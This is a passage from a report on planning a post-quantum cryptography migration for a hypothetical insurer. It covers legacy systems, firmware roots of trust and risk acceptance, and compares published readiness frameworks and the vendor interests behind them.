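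The connection between the mainframe and the gateway still depends on P-256. If the two machines share a locked room, an attacker would need to get into that room or control equipment in it. If the gateway is in another data centre, traffic protected by the old encryption may cross many kilometres of rented line. The insurer could protect that line with a pair of encryption devices that use an AES key installed by hand. The gateway also handles every payment unencrypted, so an attacker who takes control of it doesn't need to break any cryptography.

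The signature inside each payment record passes through the gateway unchanged. The bank checks it when the file arrives and keeps it for years. If somebody learns to forge P-256 signatures, neither the insurer nor the bank could rely on those records to prove who ordered an old payment. As with long-term contracts, the insurer would have to add ML-DSA timestamps before that happens. The gateway could also add an ML-DSA signature to each new file, but this helps only if the bank checks it.

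The insurer and the bank also have to close the old direct route. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) warns that an attacker with a quantum computer could impersonate any signer whose old public key people still trust. If the bank still accepts direct connections with the insurer's P-256 certificate in case the gateway breaks down, such an attacker could forge the insurer's signature and connect directly. The insurer should buy a second gateway as the backup and ask the bank to stop accepting the old certificate.

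### Isolation

Isolation means moving a system to its own part of the network and allowing only the connections it needs. Forescout recommends this for medical equipment that nobody can upgrade. It works well for the insurer's badge readers if they need to reach only one server in the same building.

Other systems have more connections than they first seem to. In *Let's Talk About Why all This OT Stuff is Connected*, Carhart (2026), who responds to attacks on industrial systems, describes the frustration of hearing experienced office-security staff ask why companies can't simply disconnect this equipment. The insurer's heating controller, for example, sends fault alarms to its manufacturer, energy readings to the finance department and temperatures to the building manager's phone, so disconnecting it would mean sending someone to read the dials.

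The insurer could still send all three through one server and block everything else. An attacker would then have to take control of that server or get inside the building. But data that leaves over an allowed connection is no safer than before, so isolation does little for a system that mainly sends medical records elsewhere.

A legacy system's isolation tends to weaken over time. An engineer may plug in a laptop that also has a mobile connection, or a manager may approve remote access for one weekend and nobody removes it. Staff should test the isolation from outside every few months.

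### Larger keys as a stopgap

The choice of larger keys depends on what the old software accepts. Besides the RSA-3072 and P-384 stopgaps, the NSA allows RSA-2048 for some legacy equipment, in a footnote that Valsorda quotes. Valsorda reads this allowance as a last resort for systems that can't use any of the stronger options.

If a card terminal supports only P-256 and RSA-2048, switching it to RSA-2048 would improve its security, provided the undisclosed attack doesn't work on RSA. Since it might, the insurer should switch only where the change is cheap and easy to reverse.

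Even the stopgap signatures are too long for the payment record's 64-byte field, because a P-384 signature takes 96 bytes and an RSA-3072 signature takes 384. If the insurer has to change the record anyway, it should make the new field long enough for an ML-DSA signature.

### Devices with a fixed root of trust

Most devices with secure boot check their software in stages. The chip uses a fixed public key to check the boot loader, which is the first program to run. The boot loader then checks the operating system, which checks later updates.

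A manufacturer can sometimes supply a new boot loader that checks the operating system with ML-DSA. The manufacturer could then truthfully advertise post-quantum firmware signatures, but the chip would still check the boot loader with RSA. An attacker who can forge RSA signatures could install a malicious boot loader that skips the ML-DSA check.

The insurer can make this attack harder on devices it already owns by blocking firmware updates over the network and having staff install them by hand. Before installing an update, staff would compare the file's SHA-256 fingerprint with one the manufacturer supplies over a post-quantum connection. This protects the updates that staff install, but not a device that an attacker can reach in some other way.

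The lasting fix is to replace the device. In its 2 December release, the NSA tells operators to make transition plans for equipment already in use, including replacement where necessary. For new purchases, Hurst suggests asking the vendor to show how to change the algorithm that checks the firmware.

Besides ML-DSA, CNSA 2.0 approves LMS and XMSS for signing firmware, according to slides from March (Stern, 2026). Like SLH-DSA, both rely only on hash functions, which is useful for a key that nobody can change for 15 years. But each signature uses up a one-time key, which the manufacturer must never reuse. If it restored its signing system from an old backup and repeated some keys, an attacker might be able to forge firmware. A buyer should ask how the manufacturer prevents this.

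NIST's definition of crypto-agility includes hardware and firmware, so a vendor that calls a device "crypto-agile" because its TLS settings can change is considering only part of that definition.

### How long old cryptography lasts

Retiring SHA-1, an older hash function, has taken decades. In 2005, researchers announced an attack that could find two inputs with the same hash faster than trial and error. Public certificate authorities had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016, and Google's Chrome browser began rejecting them in January 2017. A month later, researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. NIST has given US federal users until the end of 2030, 25 years after the 2005 attack, to phase out what remains.

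Some payment terminals needed an exception even to the 2016 deadline. In February of that year, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, let the certificate authority Symantec issue new SHA-1 certificates to the payment company Worldpay, because some of Worldpay's terminals couldn't accept anything newer.

The web moved off old certificates because a few browser makers could refuse them for everyone, but nobody has that power over mainframes and heating controllers. A government order doesn't guarantee a quick change either. US agencies had guidance, a pilot and a December 2009 deadline to adopt DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address records. Hurst notes that NIST can still find unsigned federal domains nearly 17 years later. DNSSEC should have been easier than the post-quantum migration because it didn't require replacing boot chips.

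Jason Soroko of the certificate company Sectigo expects the same this time. *Why The Post-Quantum Shift Could Leave Older IT Systems Behind* (Alspach, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN, quotes him as saying in September that companies will still have legacy systems "fully operational—and utterly insecure" well past 2035. Timothy Hollebeek of DigiCert predicted that companies will cut their plans to fit their budgets, then take three times as long as scheduled. At that pace, if the insurer planned to replace its mainframe in three years, starting in January 2027, it would finish at the end of 2035.

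Both work for companies that sell certificates, and CRN's readers sell the hardware and services needed for a migration. Their prediction is still believable because SHA-1 and DNSSEC went much the same way.

### When to accept the risk

Soroko's "utterly insecure" is too strong for some of these systems. Rob Gregory, the security chief at Optiv, told CRN that companies should consider how long their data stays valuable. The heating controller's temperature readings are worthless within a week, so there is no reason to protect them from a quantum computer in 2035. An attacker who forged the controller's firmware could turn off the heating, but wouldn't expose any medical claims if the insurer has isolated the controller properly.

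Replacing the heating system early also uses money that could protect something else. Suppose a new system costs $600,000 and lasts 15 years, or $40,000 per year. If the insurer replaces the present one in 2028 instead of 2034, it gives up six years of use worth about $240,000. That money would do more good protecting the connections that carry medical claims. This fits the measured approach that Britain's NCSC recommends for most users. The NCSC's target date of 1 January 2031 is for the most important work at organisations with more at stake, such as those that hold high-value data or run critical systems.

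This argument doesn't work for the mainframe, because a forged payment could cost more than a replacement program and the bank would have to trust P-256 for as long as the insurer does. It also fails for anything that other systems trust, such as an old certificate authority. A company that has accepted a hundred small risks should check whether several of the systems involved share a network or a key, because one forgery could then affect them all.

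A manager who accepts a risk should have to sign for it. For the heating controller, the record might look like this:

- **Cryptography:** RSA-2048 key fixed in the boot chip
- **Worst likely harm:** two days without heating in one office
- **Protection in place:** separate network, with updates installed only by hand
- **Accepted by:** the chief operating officer
- **Ends:** 31 December 2028, unless the same officer renews it
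- **Review at once if:** somebody publishes a practical attack on RSA, the manufacturer offers a new control board, or anyone asks for another connection

The record should also name someone who can disconnect the controller at short notice. Staff should try disconnecting it once on a mild day to find out whether the heating keeps running without the network.

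## Judging the readiness frameworks on offer

Companies that don't want to design their own migration programme can follow a published readiness framework, which lists steps for preparing for PQC. Consultancies, analyst firms, vendors and trade publications offer these frameworks, mostly to CIOs and CISOs. The detailed ones predate the December call, so they prepare companies for an attack by a quantum computer, not for one that might run on ordinary machines.

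### Advice from before the call

AWS's *The CISO's guide to post-quantum mandates and migrations* departs furthest from the usual advice. It is undated but appeared before the call. AWS tells security and technology chiefs to win the board's support and appoint one migration lead who reports to the executives. It also tells them to sort workloads (applications and the machines that run them) into those that a provider will upgrade, those that a provider won't upgrade in time, and those that the company must upgrade itself.

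AWS warns against a comprehensive inventory unless a regulator requires one, because it can take months and delay the migration. It recommends building monitoring tools during the migration and moving as many applications as possible to managed cloud services. In those services, which AWS sells, the provider looks after the cryptography.

AWS doesn't compare companies that used this method with companies that didn't, and some of its background facts are imprecise. It says browsers took nearly twenty years to reject SHA-1 after the first published weakness, but they took about twelve, from 2005 to 2017. It also suggests presenting CNSA 2.0's January 2027 date to the board as a purchasing deadline in industries such as financial services, but that date doesn't apply to an insurer with no national security customers.

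KPMG also writes for CISOs but puts discovery first. Its five steps are:

1. Find sensitive data that must last, trace how it moves and build a CBOM.
2. Establish who owns the work.
3. Stop buying systems that can't move to PQC.
4. Migrate in phases, relying on crypto-agility.
5. Train everyone from the board to the developers.

For the second step, KPMG advises CISOs to find allies in risk, compliance and internal audit who can bring PQC to the board's attention. That should suit an insurer, whose risk and audit managers probably report to the board already. KPMG's evidence is mostly surveys, forecasts and government deadlines. KPMG credits the Cloud Security Alliance with an estimate that a code-breaking quantum computer could arrive by 2030, but the footnote cites Forrester.

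The page ends with an offer of KPMG's cybersecurity services. KPMG also sells Q-Prep, a programme that KPMG (2026) describes as a sequence of scoping, inventory, risk ranking, a study of the new algorithms and a transition plan.

Forrester's *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program* is for security leaders at US federal agencies, though much of its advice would also work for a company. The June executive order gave each agency 30 days to name a migration lead. Forrester argues that the lead needs enough authority to make other departments take part. It advises agencies to start from their existing lists of critical systems and check whether tools they already own can discover cryptography. It treats key establishment and signatures as separate projects. It expects CBOMs for legacy hardware to be mostly unobtainable, in which case an agency would have to seek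 a waiver, new firmware or a new device.

Forrester bases this on the text of the order and its own judgement. It sells research, and offers clients a fuller blueprint and guidance sessions. Forrester also points to two requirements in the order that could improve every framework. CISA must publish the minimum contents of a CBOM within 270 days, by 19 March 2027, and NIST must finish a trial migration of some of its own systems by the end of 2027. The trial could provide the evidence about a real migration that AWS, KPMG and Forrester all lack.

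Gartner, another analyst firm, puts more emphasis on urgency. Its *Begin Transitioning to Post-Quantum Cryptography Now* predicts that the transition will take more work than preparing computers for the year 2000 did. In the public summary of a document for paying clients, Gartner adds that most IT organisations don't know what cryptography they use or who makes decisions about it. The security company Thales gives away a Gartner report on the subject, and Thales' *Is your organization ready to face the quantum challenge?* summarises the report's practical advice as building an inventory of "cryptographic metadata" and working with vendors on their plans.

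The consultancy EY similarly argues that companies that can't see their cryptographic assets and dependencies may face a complex, high-risk migration.

#### Accountable owners and migration tests

Kerner's 24 November article in the trade publication TechTarget, written in response to NIST's transition guidance, gives CIOs some of the most useful advice for companies with old and vendor-controlled systems. Kerner recommends accountable owners and practical migration tests because discovery tools can miss critical dependencies. TechTarget makes money from advertising and marketing services for technology companies, but neither recommendation requires a CIO to buy anything.

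The two recommendations work best together. Suppose the insurer's inventory lists the head of claims systems as the person who can change the program that decrypts hospitals' medical reports. The CIO asks that person to replace RSA with ML-KEM in a test copy within two weeks. They agree beforehand that the test passes only if new reports open, old reports still open, and staff can restore the old version within an hour.

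The head of claims systems might then discover that only an outside contractor can change the program, in which case the inventory's "who can change it" field can be corrected. Or they might discover that the hospitals' software has no ML-KEM option, a dependency that a scan of the insurer's own machines could not have found.

In October, MeriTalk's *Federal Post-Quantum Readiness Starts With Visibility, Experts Say* reported that federal and industry leaders wanted agencies to test changes on live systems. The insurer would do this after trying the changes on the test copy.

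Kerner refers to "owners" in the plural, while AWS and Forrester describe one person in charge of the whole programme. The insurer needs both, because the programme lead probably doesn't know how hospitals encrypt their reports, and the head of claims systems can't order the network team to update a load balancer. Encryption Consulting, which sells advice on this work, observes that decisions stall when several departments share ownership and no single executive is accountable.

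### Advice since the call

The first responses after 2 December contained more commentary than method. todb reassured readers on behalf of runZero, which sells software for finding the devices on a company's network. Checkmarx, which sells source-code scanning, called the NSA's reasons vague in *Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Now on a Faster Clock After NSA Warning* but accepted that the timeline had shortened. Its scanning could help with the insurer's 160 in-house applications but not with vendor products whose code the insurer doesn't have. In *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Kelley (2026) advised readers of a blog on databases and infrastructure to start by taking a deep breath, because so much is still unknown.

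Control Institute, a compliance website, offers more definite steps. Its *Post-Quantum Crypto*, published on 3 December for risk officers, responds to Anthropic's lattice research. It recommends making cryptographic dependencies visible, setting triggers for a review, and testing how to replace an algorithm. The site's *PQC Migration Register*, dated 7 December, is a template for security engineers that puts the inventory, milestones, evidence, owners and exceptions in one document. The site also advertises a compliance guide.

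Review triggers fix a weakness in the AWS guide, which suggests reviewing embedded devices once a year against progress in quantum hardware. If somebody published an attack on P-256 that runs on ordinary computers in February, a company on that schedule might not review its badge readers until the following January, and even then it would be checking for progress in quantum hardware. The insurer could decide now to start a review within two working days of any published practical attack on an algorithm in its inventory.

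### Comparison with public frameworks

Two government frameworks are useful for comparison because their publishers don't sell migration services. One is the Australian Signals Directorate's LATICE, which stands for Locate, Assess, Triage, Implement, and Communicate and Educate. The agency also organises its vendor questions by these phases. An organisation finds its public-key cryptography, assesses the value of the data that cryptography protects, decides what to change first, makes the changes, and keeps vendors and staff informed throughout. The agency wants organisations to have a refined plan by the end of 2026, start migrating critical systems by the end of 2028 and finish by the end of 2030.

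The other is CSWP 39, the NIST crypto-agility paper by Barker and colleagues. It is more a way to manage cryptography permanently than a migration plan. An organisation adds cryptography to its existing governance, inventories what it uses, finds the gaps in its management tools, ranks the risks, and then either migrates each system or reduces its exposure some other way. It repeats this cycle as standards and threats change.

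| | AWS | Forrester | KPMG | LATICE | CSWP 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One lead, reporting to executives | One lead, with authority over other departments | Ownership, but no particular post | Not one of the five phases | Existing governance, but no particular post |
| Defined inventory record | Three categories of workload | CBOM, with minimum contents due by March 2027 | CBOM, with no list of fields | Catalogue of public-key cryptography, and CBOMs from vendors | Inventory, with no fixed list of fields |
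| Test of completeness | None | Check existing inventories, with no method given | None | Not one of the five phases | Look for gaps in existing tools, with no estimate of what remains |
| Vendor-controlled systems | Sort by whether the vendor will upgrade in time | Require CBOMs in contracts | Change purchasing standards | 31 questions for vendors | Include suppliers in planning |
| Equipment that cannot be upgraded | Yearly review, early replacement or a managed service | Waiver, new firmware or new hardware | Describes the problem but gives no remedy | Identify hardware to replace | Put a gateway in front of it |
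| Measure of being finished | Continuing percentages, with no end point | Federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031 | None | Transition complete by the end of 2030 | None, because the cycle continues |

The row on completeness has the biggest gap. A company could follow any of the five frameworks and never learn that its scanner had missed a third of its cryptography. The insurer would have to add its own test, such as the manual check of ten random applications. LATICE has the clearest finishing date, but a company can't know whether it has finished without estimating how much cryptography it has missed.

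### Two plans for the same insurer

AWS and KPMG address the same reader and disagree about the inventory, so their methods would lead the insurer to different plans.

Following AWS, the insurer would sort its 400 applications in about three and a half weeks, using the short records it needs anyway. Suppose vendors will upgrade 150 applications in time and won't upgrade another 90, and the remaining 160 are the insurer's own. It would regularly check the release dates for the 150 upgrades and budget for replacing the 90. Its engineers would start on the insurer's own applications, beginning with TLS, and a dashboard would show how many connections use ML-KEM.

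If the insurer followed KPMG, it would start with medical claims and health records, trace them from the hospital to the archive, and build CBOMs for the systems along the way. KPMG allows one to two years for discovery and planning. If the insurer began in January 2027 and finished this phase before changing anything, migration would start between January 2028 and January 2029.

The plans would treat these systems differently:

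- The load balancer's manufacturer has promised ML-KEM in June 2027. Under AWS's plan, the insurer could install it by September. If it waited for KPMG's planning phase to end and then took three months, it would finish in April 2028 at the earliest. An attacker could record seven more months of claims. KPMG doesn't tell companies to postpone easy fixes, though, so the insurer could sensibly install the firmware anyway.
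- AWS's dashboard could show ML-KEM on every TLS connection while the hospitals' medical reports still depended on RSA. Staff who followed the reports as KPMG suggests would have a better chance of noticing.
- The mainframe payment program might rank too low in KPMG's plan, because payment details don't need decades of secrecy. But a forged signature could still send money to a thief. AWS wants companies to flag hard-coded cryptography early, which should bring the program to the engineers' attention sooner.

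AWS's categories also need some adjustment, because one product can belong to two of them. The manufacturer will upgrade the load balancer's TLS in time but can't change the RSA key in its boot chip, so it belongs in the first category for key establishment and the second for firmware signatures. If the insurer put it in only one category, it might forget to budget for a replacement.

The plans would also lead to different conversations with the board. AWS recommends calculating how much revenue depends on contracts that already require PQC or soon will. If the insurer's customers haven't asked for PQC, that figure could be close to zero even though 20 years of medical claims are exposed. KPMG's approach of working through risk and audit managers would probably inform the board better.

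The insurer could use AWS's categories for all 400 applications and limit KPMG's data-tracing approach to medical claims and health records. This would let it start on TLS early without relying on the dashboard to find encrypted files.

### Do the frameworks just repeat one another?

SC Media criticizes the industry for presenting the migration as a linear sequence of assembling a team, taking an inventory, setting priorities and migrating. It argues that an inventory is easy to recommend but very hard to carry out at scale, and that the usual network scans only reach the surface.

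Forrester writes that agencies "can't migrate what they can't see", and the IT services company Atos uses the same wording about organisations. DigiCert (2026), Forrester and Encryption Consulting all stress ownership.

Agreement among ten guides is weaker evidence when they borrow from one another. Public guidance isn't fully independent of vendors either. Staff from AWS, IBM, DigiCert and InfoSec Global contributed to the NIST draft by Newhouse and colleagues. Their expertise probably improved the draft, but a vendor whose advice matches NIST's may have helped write both.

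The best defence is that some steps recur because the work depends on them. The R Street Institute points out that an organisation can't issue new certificates before it has set up the authority that signs them. The insurer also can't question a vendor it hasn't identified. If every guide changed the order just to be original, some of those orders wouldn't work.

However, this defence covers only part of the standard sequence. To upgrade the load balancer safely, the insurer needs to know about the load balancer and the systems that connect to it, but not about all 760 known uses of public-key cryptography in its in-house applications. Technical dependencies therefore justify an inventory of each group of connected systems before that group is changed, but they don't justify delaying all changes until the full inventory is complete.

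### Scores and progress measures

Many programmes rate a company's preparations with a maturity score. Suppose a consultant gives the insurer two points each for a named owner, a written policy, an inventory, letters to vendors and staff training. The insurer could score 10 out of 10 while every connection still used P-256. A competitor that had enabled ML-KEM on all its public websites but written no policy might score 2, for having a named owner.

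Such a score is somewhat useful at the start, when a company has nothing to migrate yet and its managers want to know whether preparation is progressing. After that, it should count for less than what the company has changed.

Mark Lynd, who offers briefings to executives and audit committees, recommends reporting four numbers to the board every quarter. They include a qualitative score for crypto-agility and the percentage of the company's cryptography that uses NIST's post-quantum algorithms. The percentage is a better measure of real change, but it is accurate only if the inventory is complete. If the insurer migrates 380 of its 760 known uses of cryptography, it can report 50%, but the true figure is 33% if it has 1,140 uses in total.

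The percentage can also discourage searching. If staff find another 100 uses, it drops from 50% to 44% (380 of 860), even though the insurer knows more and is no less secure. A manager with a target to meet might prefer not to look. The board should therefore see three separate counts: uses the insurer has migrated, uses it knows about but hasn't migrated, and its estimate of those it hasn't found.

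Some of the measures AWS proposes are easy to misread, such as the ratio of validated vendor timelines to unconfirmed ones. If the policy-printing vendor confirms that it will support ML-KEM in 2034, the ratio improves, even though the insurer now has to replace that system. A count of vendors with confirmed dates before mid-2030 would be more useful.

CISA's *Strategy for Migrating to Automated PQC Discovery and Inventory Tools* (2024) sets out how discovery tools should support the assessment of civilian agencies' progress. That would save agencies from collecting every figure by hand. But anything a tool misses will be missing from both the inventory and the progress report, so the agency may appear to have nothing left to do.

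Otto writes that the December announcements made agility the real measure of readiness, ahead of faith in any single algorithm. A company can measure agility with a drill instead of a questionnaire. Every quarter, the insurer could replace one randomly chosen certificate with one that uses a different algorithm and record how many working days the job takes. If the time falls from 19 days to 3, the insurer has become better at replacing certificates. The drill doesn't cover firmware or stored files, which would need their own drills.

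### What the publishers sell

Much of the advice directs readers to the adviser's own products or services. IBM markets its discovery tool to CIOs as a way to get a CBOM for every code repository. DigiCert gives advice on ownership and visibility, then promotes its own discovery services. KPMG offers a Q-Prep Rapid Assessment and is piloting an automated risk tool. AWS instead warns against long inventories and recommends moving applications to the kind of services it sells.

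Even the predicted dates can help vendors make sales. *Gartner just put a date on the quantum threat* (2024) reports Gartner's prediction that quantum computers will make today's public-key cryptography unsafe by 2029 and fully breakable by 2034. The writer, who helps companies compile inventories, welcomes a firm date because it tends to prompt companies to spend. Thales uses the 2029 prediction to promote the Gartner report it gives away. The 2029 date could still be right, and some researchers without a product to sell have named the same year.

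Advice from a company with a commercial interest can still be right, but it is best checked against a source that doesn't share that interest. AWS and KPMG gain from different answers to the inventory question, so their agreement on ownership and tougher purchasing terms is more persuasive than agreement between two scanner companies. The Australian Signals Directorate, NIST and the R Street Institute all recommend an inventory and have no scanner to sell, so the case for taking one doesn't depend on the vendors, though the case for buying a particular tool might.

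Advice that could reduce its publisher's income also deserves some credit. AWS tells boards that they don't need to re-encrypt all their stored data, because a quantum computer doesn't threaten standard 256-bit symmetric encryption. This could save the insurer a large and pointless project. The insurer still has to deal with the RSA key that protects the database's AES key. If someone may already have copied both the database and the protected AES key, the insurer should also re-encrypt the data with a new AES key, although that can't protect the stolen copy.

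If the insurer hires a consultancy to build its inventory, it can write the missing completeness test into the contract. It might hold back a quarter of the fee until its own staff have checked ten random applications by hand and confirmed that the consultancy found an agreed share of the uses of cryptography in them. It should also ask for the results as a CBOM in an open format, so it can change consultants without starting again.

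### Smaller firms

The best reason to use a ready-made framework is that many companies have nobody to design one. *The Quantum Clock Is Ticking* (Al-Khalidi, 2026) recommends a comprehensive inventory that includes forgotten keys, certificates and the credentials that machines and programs use to log in to one another. It also recommends putting authentication and identity management ahead of encryption alone. Al-Khalidi co-founded Axiad, whose software ranks identity risks. A comprehensive inventory is a lot of work for a small IT team, but the team could start one in a spreadsheet.

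One of the insurer's repair shops needs even less. It has an old program for uploading claims, a hosted accounts package, an email service and no security staff. It could sort its systems into AWS's three categories in an afternoon. The accounts and email providers will probably upgrade their own services, and the upload program needs replacing. The shop has no software of its own to migrate, so it has no reason to buy a code scanner. It could send two or three of the Australian questions to each supplier.

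The insurer could put this on one page and send it to every repair shop. That would also help the insurer, because it can't switch off P-256 on the claims portal until the shops have replaced their upload programs.
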